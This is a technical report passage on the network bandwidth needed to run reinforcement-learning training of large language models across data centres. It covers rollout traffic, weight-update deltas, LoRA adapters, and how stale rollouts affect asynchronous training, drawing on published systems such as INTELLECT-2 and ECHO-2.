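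A screen recording could use less data per image than separate screenshots, because most of the screen stays the same from one frame to the next. If each recording takes 1 megabit per second and the model writes 50 tokens per second in each session, the reference fleet would run 100,000 sessions at once and the recordings would need 100 Gbit/s. A developer who needed to save bandwidth would send only the frames the model looked at. Computer use is therefore where a link cap would affect rollouts the most, and where the choice of image format matters more than the design of the RL system.

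### Rules, tests and judge models

Reward scoring usually returns a single number, which takes little bandwidth to send. The traffic from scoring depends mainly on whether the rollout has to be sent to another site to be scored.

Neither bandwidth nor delay constrains scoring by rules or tests. This scoring needs only ordinary processors, so the developer can run it next to the fleet, as in the INTELLECT-2 experiment. The correct answer or the tests arrive with the task, and the reward adds a few bytes to the rollout.

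Judge models read the whole rollout and need accelerators. A judge at the learner's site reads text that has to be sent there anyway. If the model being trained does the grading, as in DeepSeek's method, the judging can run on the fleet, and the text doesn't have to leave the site to be judged. A judge at a third site would need its own copy of every rollout, but not the log-probabilities, so the reference run would send it 5 million tokens a second at 4 bytes each, or 0.16 Gbit/s. If the judge also looked at screenshots, those would make up most of the traffic. A judge that ranks several attempts at the same task needs all of them in one place.

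Developers already have reasons to move judges elsewhere. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an RL system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba. Four GPUs reserved for a 7-billion-parameter judge were busy only 7.4% of the time, because scoring comes in short bursts. In another experiment, moving the judge to a shared on-demand computing service raised average GPU use from 6% to 88% and cut the time to produce a batch of rollouts from 158 to 77 seconds. The GPUs that had been waiting to score could now generate rollouts.

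The calls to the remote judge carried at most 5.2 MB and added 0.01 seconds on average and 2.1 seconds at worst. Gao and colleagues used Alibaba's own network, which was probably faster than a capped link would be, but the payload sizes should be the same on other networks. Sending 5.2 MB takes about 4 milliseconds at 10 Gbit/s. The delay also matters little because scoring happens once per rollout, and a rollout takes minutes.

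### Sandboxes in other regions

Agentic tasks also need sandboxes, isolated environments where the model can run commands and edit files. Sandboxes run on ordinary processors (CPUs), which developers can rent almost anywhere. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that Cursor's training job used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four, so at least one region had sandboxes but no GPUs. Each sandbox was a small virtual machine with a full development environment, and Cursor's platform could start more than 500 a second in each cluster.

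At every turn, the fleet sends a command to the sandbox and gets the output back. Gao and colleagues put a typical exchange at between a few kilobytes and a few megabytes, and the largest they measured was 2.7 MB. They conclude that accumulated delay matters more than bandwidth, because a rollout can involve hundreds or thousands of exchanges. The software-engineering tasks in their tests took 30 to 50 turns. With a round trip of 100 milliseconds, roughly the delay between continents, 50 turns would add 5 seconds and 1,000 exchanges would add 100 seconds. The average training step in their profile took 366 seconds, so the delay would have little effect on the shorter tasks.

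The chips can work on other rollouts during the delay. RadixArk kept up to 128 rollouts open at once, with roughly 90 to 100 generating text at any moment while others waited for tools. If the sandboxes are farther away, more rollouts have to be open at once to keep the chips busy.

Bandwidth also matters for the program that runs the agent and passes messages between the model and the sandbox. According to *Miles v0.1*, this program sends the model the full conversation again at every turn. For a rollout of 50,000 tokens over 50 equal turns, it sends about 1.3 million tokens in total, or 5 MB at 4 bytes each, compared with 0.2 MB for the conversation itself. The reference fleet would complete 100 such rollouts a second, so putting the program at a different site from the model would use 4 Gbit/s. Running it at the same site as the model, or sending only the new part of the conversation each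 time, would avoid nearly all of this traffic.

The other is starting the sandbox, which begins from a container image, a package with the files and software that the task needs. Gao and colleagues found that starting up took about 15% of a training step and could take hundreds of seconds in production, partly because many machines downloading images at once saturated the network. If each of the 100 rollouts a second fetched a 1 GB image (an assumed size) over the link between sites, they would need 800 Gbit/s. But images don't change between attempts, so a developer can keep copies next to the sandboxes. Ten thousand different images would total 10 TB, which a 10 Gbit/s connection could deliver in a little over two hours.

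### Discarding rollouts before they cross the link

When scoring happens at the fleet's site, the fleet can also drop less useful rollouts before sending the rest. The safest ones to drop are those the learner can't learn from. In group-based methods such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model makes several attempts at each task, and the learner compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all the attempts get the same reward, the learner has no difference to learn from. *Miles v0.1* lets developers filter out these groups.

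How much this saves depends on the difficulty of the tasks. Suppose each group has eight independent attempts that either pass or fail. If the model passes a task half the time, fewer than 1% of groups have eight identical results. If it passes 90% of the time, or fails 90% of the time, 43% do. A developer whose tasks are mostly too easy or too hard could cut the traffic almost in half without affecting training, though choosing better tasks would also save computation.

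Many RL systems don't train on rollouts beyond a certain staleness, so sending those rollouts between sites also wastes bandwidth. *Miles v0.1* checks staleness when the learner collects a batch, by which time a rollout from another site would already have crossed the link. A developer short of bandwidth could keep the waiting rollouts at the fleet's site and check them there. Gao and colleagues start more rollouts than they need and cancel the slowest once they have enough. They did this to avoid waiting for slow or broken sandboxes, but it also avoids sending the unfinished rollouts to the learner.

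Filtering out more rollouts before sending them saves bandwidth but uses extra computing. Hugging Face mentions one GRPO variant that generates more rollouts than it needs and then filters them. If the reference fleet sent only a quarter of the rollouts it generated, plain rollout traffic would drop from 0.32 to 0.08 Gbit/s, which hardly justifies the extra computing. With routing records at two bytes per choice, traffic would drop from 39 to about 10 Gbit/s, a large enough saving to matter.

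Dropping rollouts because they scored badly is riskier, since the learner uses failed attempts to make the same mistakes less likely. It would be better to keep some successes and some failures and send the average reward of the whole group, so that the learner can still tell how good each attempt was. But the fleet does four times as much work for each token the learner trains on, which few developers would accept unless bandwidth were scarcer than chips.

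## How large is a weight update, and how far does it compress?

After each step of the reference run, the learner at site A has a new version of the model, and the fleet at site B needs it. Suppose the learner sends the whole checkpoint in an 8-bit format once every 10 minutes:

1 TB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 600 seconds = 13 Gbit/s

A BF16 checkpoint is twice as large and needs 27 Gbit/s. Pretraining the same model with a merge every 100 steps needs 16 Gbit/s each way. A link cap would therefore restrict an RL run that sent full checkpoints about as much as it would restrict low-communication pretraining.

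These figures also assume that only one copy crosses the link. At 25 chips per copy, 10,000 accelerators could hold 400 copies of the model. If each copy fetched its own BF16 checkpoint from site A, the traffic would reach about 11 Tbit/s. Developers can easily avoid this. In *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the learner sent each update to one machine per region, which forwarded it to the others.

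Full checkpoints can be sent quickly within a single site. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* reports moving a 1 TB version of Kimi K2 from learner to fleet in 53 seconds with a standard broadcast, and in 7.2 seconds when all the learner's chips sent their shares directly to the chips that needed them. Transfers over slow links take much longer. Miahi and Belilovsky note that sending 62 GB of weights to the fleet took 14 minutes on average in the INTELLECT-2 experiment.

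### Why rounding hides most of the changes

The learner keeps two copies of each weight. The optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, works on a 32-bit master copy. The model runs on a copy rounded to BF16, both on the learner and across the fleet. An RL step changes nearly every master weight, but the fleet needs new data only for weights whose rounded value has changed.

BF16 uses one bit for the sign, eight for the power of two, and seven for the position between that power of two and the next. Seven bits give 128 evenly spaced values in each interval, 0.0078 apart between 1 and 2 and 0.0625 apart between 8 and 16. Because the spacing grows with the weight, the effect of a change depends on its size relative to the weight. A master weight that sits exactly on a BF16 value has to move by half the spacing, which is at most 1/256 of the weight, before it rounds differently.

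RL steps are much smaller than that. Most published RL runs use the optimizer Adam, or its variant AdamW, which computes each step roughly like this:

step = learning rate × (average recent gradient ÷ usual size of the gradient)

A larger gradient raises both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so the ratio usually stays at or below 1 and the step is no larger than the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that the ratio cannot exceed 10 with the default settings of PyTorch, a machine learning library, or 1.41 with the settings used for the Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models. They trained with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is typical for RL.

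Take a weight of 0.01, close to the median in several of the models they examined:

- The change needed is about 0.01 ÷ 256, or 4 × 10⁻⁵.
- Each step moves the weight by about 3 × 10⁻⁶.
- The master copy therefore has to move in the same direction for about 13 steps before the BF16 value changes.

The 1/256 rule slightly overstates how far a weight of 0.01 must move before its stored value changes. Half the exact spacing at 0.01 is 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, which takes about ten steps. A weight of 0.0005 needs to move by only 2 × 10⁻⁶, so a single step could change it. With steps of 3 × 10⁻⁶, this is true of weights up to about 0.0008 (256 × 3 × 10⁻⁶), and 95% to 98% of the weights in the five models were larger than that.

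Small steps only partly explain why so few weights change. If every weight of 0.01 moved steadily in one direction, each would cross a rounding boundary about every 20 steps, so 5% of them would change at each step. The measured share is about 1%, probably because gradients often change sign from one batch to the next, so many steps cancel out.

When a change is too small to show in a delta, the learner keeps it in the master copy, and it appears in a later delta if the weight keeps moving the same way. The gradients themselves are dense, with about 99% of entries nonzero, so skipping zeros does not shrink the gradient exchange inside the learner. Sparse deltas also wouldn't work well in pretraining, where learning rates are around 10⁻⁴, according to Ruan and colleagues, or about a hundred times higher than in RL.

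### Building and applying a delta

Miahi and Belilovsky built a method called PULSESync on this effect. For each update:

1. The learner rounds its new weights to BF16 and compares them, bit by bit, with the previous BF16 version.
2. It lists the position and new value of every weight that differs.
3. It sorts the positions and stores the distance from each one to the next, because small numbers take fewer bytes.
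4. It compresses the list with a general-purpose algorithm and attaches a checksum of the complete new weights.
5. Each machine in the fleet unpacks the list, overwrites the changed weights and verifies the checksum.

The delta contains new values instead of differences. Adding differences would cause small rounding errors that build up over hundreds of updates, while overwriting gives the fleet exactly the same bits as a full checkpoint would.

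To measure how much the weights change, they trained five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. Each model trained for 400 steps, with four repeats. About 99% of BF16 values stayed the same from one step to the next, and about 98% did even in the worst steps. The share was lowest around step 20, when the learning rate reached its full value, which supports the rounding explanation.

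For a 7-billion-parameter model, the update shrank from a 14 GB full checkpoint to a delta of about 140 MB. Miahi and Belilovsky assumed 50 seconds of computing between updates and asked how fast a link would keep the chips busy 90% of the time. The transfer would have to finish in about 5.6 seconds, which takes 20 Gbit/s for the full checkpoint and 0.2 Gbit/s for the delta.

They also used PULSESync in RL over the public internet, with about 400 megabits per second between the learner and the fleet. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics and programming at a lower learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and the average update was 108 MB. Accuracy rose by about 50 percentage points on both tasks, and every update passed its checksum. They estimate that a machine on this link can download and apply an update in about 4 seconds, compared with 281 seconds for a full checkpoint. The checksums are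 strong evidence that the method is exact, but these models are less than a hundredth the size of the reference model.

Deltas make recovery harder. *NeMo-DCR* (2026), which describes a delta system for trillion-parameter models, notes that each delta can be applied only to the version it was computed from, and that a rare error persists into every later version. Miahi and Belilovsky therefore had the learner publish a full checkpoint every 50 steps. A machine that joins late or fails a checksum downloads the latest checkpoint and applies the deltas since then.

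### How much changes in larger models

Hu and colleagues developed a similar method, SparseRL-Sync, and tested it on larger models. With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, between 99.3% and 99.4% of BF16 values stayed the same at each update in all five kinds of RL they compared, which included asynchronous training and tasks with tools. Across four models from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, the share never fell below about 98%. The largest model passed 99.5% within a few steps.

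The share of weights that change at each update depends heavily on the number format. In one run with the 30-billion-parameter model, 99.5% of the 32-bit master weights changed at each update, compared with 0.61% of the BF16 values and 0.07% of the values in the 8-bit format FP8. Coarser formats have wider gaps between values, so rounding removes more of the small changes. Developers increasingly run their rollout fleets in 8-bit or 4-bit formats to save memory and time, which also makes their deltas smaller.

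The size of a delta follows from three numbers:

size = parameters × share of values changed × bytes per changed value

In the simplest encoding, each changed value takes six bytes, four for its position and two for the value. Hu and colleagues reduced this to 3.2 bytes by storing the distances between positions in two bytes and compressing the values. With 0.62% of values changed, a BF16 delta is then about 100 times smaller than the checkpoint. Across their four models, deltas were 60 to 101 times smaller. They trained the 30-billion-parameter model for 500 steps with full updates and with deltas. The weights matched bit for bit at every update, and the average rewards agreed to four decimal places.

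AuroraRL reports less favourable figures for some models. Ruan and colleagues found that one RL step changed 1.12% of values in Qwen3-4B, 1.85% in Qwen2.5-72B and 2.56% in Llama3-8B. Their encoding stores distances under 128 between changed values in one byte, and it cut an update for Qwen3-8B from 15.6 GB to 202 MB. The learner starts sending a delta before it has finished computing it, and splits the data across several connections so that one stalled connection does not delay the others. For models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, throughput was within 9% of an ideal system in one data centre. They calculated the ideal figure by replacing the transfer times in the measured run.

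They expected very large mixture-of-experts models to do even better because only the experts chosen for some token receive an update, but measurements by Hu and colleagues suggest otherwise. In their 30-billion-parameter model, 98% of the expert weight arrays had at least one changed value at every one of ten consecutive updates. As in pretraining, the learner can't skip whole experts, so the saving comes from individual values that stay the same.

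Compression can also be much weaker on the same kind of model. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AReaL-DTE*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the same 30-billion-parameter model family that Hu and colleagues used. Their deltas were 2.5 to 2.9 GB, only about 16 times smaller than the full 44.5 GB update. They report that fewer than 2% of values changed, so the share may have been up to three times higher than in the SparseRL-Sync runs. Differences in training settings and file formats probably explain the rest of the gap. A 100-fold reduction is therefore a good result that a developer cannot count on for every run.

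Peng and colleagues were mainly trying to reduce the work around the transfer. To find which weights changed, the learner normally keeps a copy of the previous weights, which would take another 2 TB of memory in the reference run. Their system instead recomputes the old weights by running the AdamW step backwards. It synchronised weights up to 3.2 times faster than the PULSE method over links of 0.1 to 10 Gbit/s. This speedup hardly matters for a link cap, which applies only to the bytes that cross the link.

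A developer facing a link cap could also now send deltas using existing tools. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) describes a version for its open-source RL library TRL, in which the learner uploads a file of changed values to cloud storage and the fleet downloads it. verl's *Delta Weight Sync* documents a similar option and reports that about 1% to 3% of bytes change.

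### Evidence at a trillion parameters

Two published figures come from models of about the reference run's size. Fireworks AI, which ran the rollout models for Cursor's Composer 2, gives an example in which the full checkpoint was 1,024 GiB (1.1 TB) and the average delta was 20.3 GiB (about 22 GB), or 1.98% of the checkpoint. Cursor reports in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* that Composer 2's deltas compressed to "a handful of gigabytes", even though the RL run updated all 1.04 trillion parameters.

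In Cursor's run, each of the learner's chips kept its previous upload in memory and sent only the difference, so all the chips shared the work of uploading. Compression and uploading ran in the background and never delayed training.

The two figures differ by a factor of perhaps three to ten. They probably describe different runs, since Fireworks AI calls its example a "sample setup" and does not say it came from Composer 2. The number format could also explain much of the gap. Cursor's learner ran the expert layers in a 4-bit format to match fast inference in the fleet, and 4-bit values change less often than 8-bit or BF16 ones. Fireworks AI doesn't give the format of its checkpoint, but 1.1 TB is consistent with a trillion parameters at one byte each.

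Measurements of FP8 models cover a similar range. At the 0.07% that Hu and colleagues measured, a trillion-parameter model would need about 2 GB per update, counting three bytes per changed value. *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (Jiang, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the cloud company Modal, reported an FP8 run in which about 0.5% of values changed per step, which would give about 15 GB for the same model. Differences in learning rate and encoding could therefore produce both published figures even if the basic method were the same. Cursor's phrase is also too loose for a precise comparison.

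The table applies the measured shares to the reference run. For the BF16 deltas it uses 3.2 bytes per changed value.

| What the learner sends every 10 minutes | Size | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint, BF16 | 2 TB | 27 Gbit/s |
| Full checkpoint, 8-bit | 1 TB | 13 Gbit/s |
| BF16 delta, 2.56% of values changed | 82 GB | 1.1 Gbit/s |
| BF16 delta, 0.62% of values changed | 20 GB | 0.26 Gbit/s |
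| FP8 delta, 0.07% of values changed | 2 GB | 0.03 Gbit/s |

A 20 GB delta needs about as much bandwidth as the plain text of the rollouts, which is 24 GB per step in the other direction. If the fleet also sends router-replay records, those become by far the largest flow. The delta needs about a sixtieth of the bandwidth of pretraining with uncompressed merges every 100 steps. Compressing those merges as heavily as Covenant-72B did would reduce pretraining to 0.7 Gbit/s and make the gap much narrower, but that compression discards information. Deltas are exact, and Cursor has used them on a trillion-parameter model.

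### What makes deltas larger

The learning rate has the most direct effect. Larger steps push more weights across a rounding boundary, and the share that changes grows roughly in proportion to the learning rate while that share is small. If 1% of values change at 3 × 10⁻⁶, about 10% might change at 3 × 10⁻⁵, and a delta for the reference model would then be 200 to 300 GB. Training stability limits how far a developer can raise the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky found that rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made RL unstable, but they tested only small models on mathematics, so other models or training methods might tolerate higher rates.

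Updates could also compress differently under another optimizer. Nearly all the evidence comes from Adam, which limits how far each weight can move in a step. Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts each matrix of weights as a whole and sets no such limit for individual weights. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the choice between Muon and AdamW changes the size of the steps and how they are distributed across the matrix. Jiang says that whether updates stay sparse under Muon is an open question, and that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have adopted Muon for training after pretraining. If they have, the results so far may not apply to some of the largest open models.

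Still, there is no obvious reason Muon would rule out deltas. Rounding hides any small enough change, whichever optimizer produced it, so a Muon run with equally small steps should also leave most BF16 values unchanged. Comparing consecutive checkpoints from a large Muon run would settle this, and any developer that has them could do so easily.

Periodic full checkpoints can take more traffic than the deltas. Fireworks AI says its example cut traffic by about 94% over 50 steps, counting the full checkpoints sent at intervals. Sending a full checkpoint at every step would have taken 51,200 GiB, so the reduced traffic was about 3,070 GiB. Deltas for 48 steps account for only about 970 GiB of that, and the remaining two thirds is about two full checkpoints.

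In the reference run, sending a full 2 TB checkpoint every 50 steps would add an average of 40 GB per step to a 20 GB delta. This traffic is easy to avoid under a link cap because the fleet's site already has the latest weights and can save its own full copies for machines that join late or need to recover. Only the initial checkpoint has to cross the link, unless the site loses its copies.

Longer gaps between updates make each delta larger but reduce the total traffic. Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 98% of BF16 values were the same after 8 steps, and more than 97% after 32. A single delta covering 32 steps might therefore be three times as large as a one-step delta, while 32 separate deltas would take 32 times as much data as one. The combined delta is smaller because some weights return to their old values and many change repeatedly. Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth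 update, about 72% to 77% of the changed positions had already changed in an earlier update.

*Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared models with the versions they started from and found that the share of changed weights gradually rises as RL continues. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work that found 5% to 30% of parameters changed over a whole run. Even at 30%, a single delta covering the reference model's entire run would take about 0.7 TB: 0.6 TB for the new values and 0.125 TB for one bit per parameter to mark which had changed. A developer short of bandwidth could therefore save a lot of it by updating the fleet less often, if the training can tolerate rollouts from older weights.

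### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes updates small in another way. The developer freezes the original model and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. For each large weight matrix W, with m rows and n columns, the adapter contains two thin matrices, A (m × r) and B (r × n), and the model uses:

W + A × B

An adapter of rank r has (m + n) × r parameters, compared with m × n in the original matrix. The fleet receives the frozen model once, and the learner then sends only the adapter.

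The adapter's size depends on its rank and on the shape of the matrices. Suppose each expert in the reference model consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072. With 256 experts in each of 60 layers, that makes 46,080 matrices with about 1 trillion parameters in total, as in the reference model. At rank 32, the adapter for one matrix has 327,680 parameters, about 1.5% of the original 22 million. Adapters for all the experts would have 15 billion parameters and take 30 GB in BF16.

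That is larger than the 20 GB delta from training all the weights. Deltas don't help much with adapters, because adapter weights are small and nearly all of them change at every step, so Hu and colleagues send adapters whole. LoRA saves less bandwidth on mixture-of-experts models because their weights are spread over thousands of fairly small matrices. A LoRA update becomes much smaller than a delta if the developer uses a lower rank or leaves most of the experts frozen. At rank 1, the adapters for all the experts would take about 0.9 GB per update, or 0.013 Gbit/s in the reference run.

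An adapter also makes recovery simpler. Each update contains the whole adapter, so a machine that has missed ten updates needs only the latest one, and the learner doesn't have to keep a copy of the previous weights to work out what changed.

There is some reason to expect that such a small adapter can learn as much as full training in RL. Fireworks AI suggests that RL provides only a few bits of information per rollout. If the reference run's rollouts averaged 30,000 tokens, the fleet would produce 100,000 rollouts per step and 100 million in a thousand steps. Those rollouts would provide several hundred million bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for all the experts has about 470 million parameters of 16 bits each, or 7.5 billion bits. This argument is rough, because training might not use an adapter's capacity efficiently.

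*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, describes the best-known experiments, which were small in scale. It reported that LoRA matched full training in RL on mathematics problems, even at rank 1, with models of about 8 billion parameters. Those problems have short, checkable answers, so the results may not carry over to a long run on many kinds of agentic task. Cursor trained all of Composer 2's parameters, but it had enough bandwidth to send deltas and so didn't need LoRA to save bandwidth. A developer under a very tight bandwidth cap would have to choose between a low-rank adapter, which might learn less, and a full-parameter delta sent less often.

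## How often does the rollout fleet need new weights?

Over a 10 Gbit/s link, the reference run's 20 GB delta takes 16 seconds to reach site B, while a full BF16 checkpoint takes about 27 minutes. The learner completes a step every 10 minutes, so it is more than two steps ahead by the time the checkpoint arrives. The effect of this lag depends on whether the fleet stops to wait for the new weights.

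### Synchronous and asynchronous RL

In synchronous RL, the fleet generates a batch of rollouts, the learner trains on it, and the fleet starts the next batch only when it has the new weights, so every rollout comes from the current model. Hu and colleagues note that when the same chips generate rollouts and train, the weights usually move only within a machine. If the fleet is at another site, both the fleet and the learner wait while the weights cross the link. Limiting that wait to 5% of a 10-minute step allows at most 30 seconds for the transfer, which requires 533 Gbit/s for a full 2 TB checkpoint or 5.3 Gbit/s for a 20 GB delta.

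Synchronous RL wastes time even inside one building, because each batch has to wait for its slowest rollout. *DORA* (2026), which describes an RL system from the Chinese company Meituan, points out that discarding the longest rollouts is a poor solution because they are often the most valuable for training.

In asynchronous RL, the fleet keeps generating rollouts with its current weights while the learner computes new ones and the link delivers them. The transfer can therefore take as long as the interval between updates. With an update after every step, the transfer can take 10 minutes instead of 30 seconds, which cuts the required bandwidth by a factor of 20. If a developer's link is too slow even for that, they can send updates less often, but the rollouts will then come from older weights.

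Asynchronous RL already works on large models. Meituan used it in production, on thousands of accelerators, to train a mixture-of-experts model with about 500 billion parameters. Cursor also used it to train Composer 2, which has twice as many parameters.

### Bandwidth and staleness in the reference run

Two formulas describe the trade-off:

bandwidth = update size ÷ time allowed for the transfer

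staleness = (transfer time + rollout time) ÷ time per learner step

The second one counts the steps the learner completes after it finishes a version of the weights, while those weights cross the link and the fleet writes a rollout with them. That count is the lag for a rollout that starts as soon as the weights arrive. A rollout that starts just before the next version arrives lags by up to one more update interval. Time that a finished rollout spends in a queue at the learner also adds to the lag.

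If a rollout in the reference run has 30,000 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second, the rollout takes 10 minutes. The figures below are calculations that leave out queueing.

| Link | What the learner sends | Transfer time | Staleness in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | Full checkpoint, every step | 2.7 minutes | 1.3 to 2.3 |
| 27 Gbit/s | Full checkpoint, every step | 10 minutes | 2 to 3 |
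| 10 Gbit/s | Full checkpoint, every third step | 27 minutes | 3.7 to 6.7 |
| 10 Gbit/s | 20 GB delta, every step | 16 seconds | 1 to 2 |
| 0.32 Gbit/s | 20 GB delta, every step | 8.3 minutes | 1.8 to 2.8 |

The last row assumes the same bandwidth that plain-text rollouts need in the opposite direction. Any link that can carry the rollouts can therefore deliver deltas with less than one step of extra delay. A 10 Gbit/s link can also deliver full checkpoints if training tolerates rollouts up to seven steps old.

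### INTELLECT-2, step by step

INTELLECT-2 is the best-documented case of RL over slow links. Jaghouar and colleagues started from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model already trained heavily with RL. A trusted cluster trained the model, and contributors' machines around the world generated the rollouts. The tasks were mathematics and Python programming problems with checkable answers.

For each learner step, the fleet wrote 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 problems. The learner made eight optimizer updates from them, using 512 rollouts each time, and then published the full 62 GB of weights. Relay servers passed the file on in pieces, so a machine could start downloading before a relay had all of it. The broadcast took 14 minutes on average:

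62 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 840 seconds = 590 megabits per second

If a download arrived corrupted, the machine skipped that version and waited for the next, because a retry would probably have finished too late to be useful.

In the first of two main experiments, the prompts asked for 1,000 to 4,000 tokens of reasoning. The learner had enough verified rollouts for a batch about 22 minutes after each broadcast, and one learner step also took about 22 minutes. The formula gives (14 + 22) ÷ 22 = 1.6, which rounds up to the two steps of staleness the team had chosen. If each stage had waited for the previous one, a step would have taken 58 minutes instead of 22.

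In the second experiment, the requested length was up to 10,000 tokens. Collecting a batch took 29 minutes and a learner step took 21 minutes, so the staleness was (14 + 29) ÷ 21 = 2.05 steps, slightly more than the schedule allowed. Jaghouar and colleagues nevertheless report almost no idle time on the training GPUs.

The fleet did about 4.5 times as much computation as the learner, partly because the team discarded problems on which all 16 attempts got the same reward and kept generating until it had a full batch of useful ones. The discarded work didn't require sending any more weights to the fleet.

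The resulting model was slightly better than QwQ-32B on most tests:

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the earlier RL, which had left little room for improvement, and the drop on IFEval to training only on mathematics and code. They didn't train a synchronous version at this size, so these scores can't show whether staleness did any harm. The run is stronger evidence that the logistics work. Sending a delta a hundredth the size of the full weights would have cut the 14-minute broadcast to about 8 seconds, and nearly all the staleness would have come from generating the rollouts.

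### ECHO-2 and the cost of slow transfers

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO-2*, worked out how many rollout machines a developer needs when the weights take a long time to arrive. The learner needs R rollouts per step and publishes new weights every κ steps. The transfer and the writing of κ × R rollouts both have to fit into the time the learner takes for κ steps, so the fleet has to produce at least:

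rollouts per second = κ × R ÷ (κ × step time − transfer time)

In Xiao and colleagues' tests with 8-billion-parameter models, a transfer took 1,437 seconds and a learner step about 1,631 seconds. Publishing new weights after every step would leave only 194 seconds for generating rollouts, so by this rule the fleet would have to be 8.4 times as fast as with instant transfers. Publishing every second step reduces the multiple to 1.8, and every third step to 1.4. The rule is conservative because it treats transfer time as lost, although the machines can keep generating rollouts with the old weights. The researchers also derive that the worst-case staleness in their setting is one step more than the interval between updates.

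The learner ran on four data-centre GPUs and the fleet on consumer graphics cards, with each download capped at 100 megabits per second. The machines forwarded pieces of each new version of the weights to one another. Without forwarding, the transfer took 1,830 seconds and the learner was idle for 132 seconds per step.

Reaching a given accuracy cost about a third less than with conventional systems in one data centre, because the consumer cards were much cheaper to rent. Accuracy stayed within about 5% of the synchronous baseline when the limit on staleness was three, four or six steps, but training became unstable at eleven. With a limit of three steps, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 35.8 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.3 for a conventional system, and the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 33.6, compared with 34.1.

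Xiao and colleagues still sent full weights and list deltas as future work. A delta for an 8-billion-parameter model would be roughly 160 MB and would take 13 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. For a developer who sends deltas, the transfer term in the capacity rule becomes almost negligible.

### Where learning starts to degrade

Studies often count staleness in steps, but the number of optimizer updates per step varies. One step contained eight updates in INTELLECT-2 and two in ECHO-2, so the eleven steps of staleness that destabilised ECHO-2 were 22 updates. Many other experiments make one update per step.

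Before the main INTELLECT-2 run, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with weight updates delayed by up to four steps. Its rewards rose as fast as those of a synchronous run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter model in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their learner pauses if it gets more than a set number of steps ahead of the fleet. Limits of four and eight steps worked equally well, and their recommended recipe, ScaleRL, uses eight.

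Newer results are less reassuring about a lag of eight steps. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, also used an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that larger lags slowed the first 400 steps of learning, most of all when the limit was eight. *Stale but Stable* (2026) compared two runs that differed only in their lag. With a lag of one step, the benchmark score stayed near 0.30. With a lag of eight, it peaked near 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14 by step 449, so stopping the experiment early would have made the longer lag look better.

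Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, suggest that some of the disagreement arises because counting steps ignores how far the model moves in each one. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using GRPO without any correction for stale data, and varied both the learning rate and the number of updates between weight transfers. The product of the two predicted which runs would collapse. In the main experiment, all runs with a product up to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ stayed stable, and all those at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or above collapsed. Extra runs narrowed the boundary to between 2.56 and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the fleet could go 16 updates without new weights but not 32.

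The failing runs often improved before collapsing. They collapsed after 320 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ and after 32 at 10⁻⁶. Among these runs, transferring weights less often did not make the collapse come sooner. A lower learning rate can therefore make an unstable run look healthy for longer without fixing it.

The boundary varies between systems. INTELLECT-2 used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, and its two steps of staleness amounted to at least 16 updates. The product is about 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, above the level at which the small models collapsed, yet its rewards kept rising. Jaghouar and colleagues limited the size of each update more tightly than Song and colleagues did, and used a different base model. Song and colleagues recommend measuring the boundary for each model and training setup.

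A lower learning rate helps a developer under a link cap because it makes each delta smaller and lets the fleet go longer without an update. If both effects carry over to large models, halving the learning rate would cut the bandwidth for weights by more than half. The model would then need more steps to learn the same amount, which would take more computing time.

In the reference run, staleness is one to three steps with deltas, well inside the range that was safe in most of these experiments. With full checkpoints over a 10 Gbit/s link, it is four to seven steps, close to the upper end. Shorter learner steps would increase staleness. If the learner took one step a minute, a 10-minute rollout would be ten steps old even over a perfect link, and a 1 Gbit/s link would add almost three more. Each of those steps would use a tenth of the data, so a developer would probably lower the learning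 rate too, which makes the higher staleness less worrying than it looks.

### Correcting for stale rollouts

To reweight a token from a stale rollout, the learner uses an importance weight, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. A token that the current model is twice as likely to write as the old one gets a weight of 2.

The importance weights become erratic as the fleet's model and the learner's drift apart, and a few extreme weights can dominate an update. *GEPO* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured this in RL with simulated network delays of up to 1,800 seconds, which left the fleet at most 64 steps behind the learner. Longer delays were associated with larger differences between the models, more erratic importance weights and worse estimates of which behaviour to reinforce.

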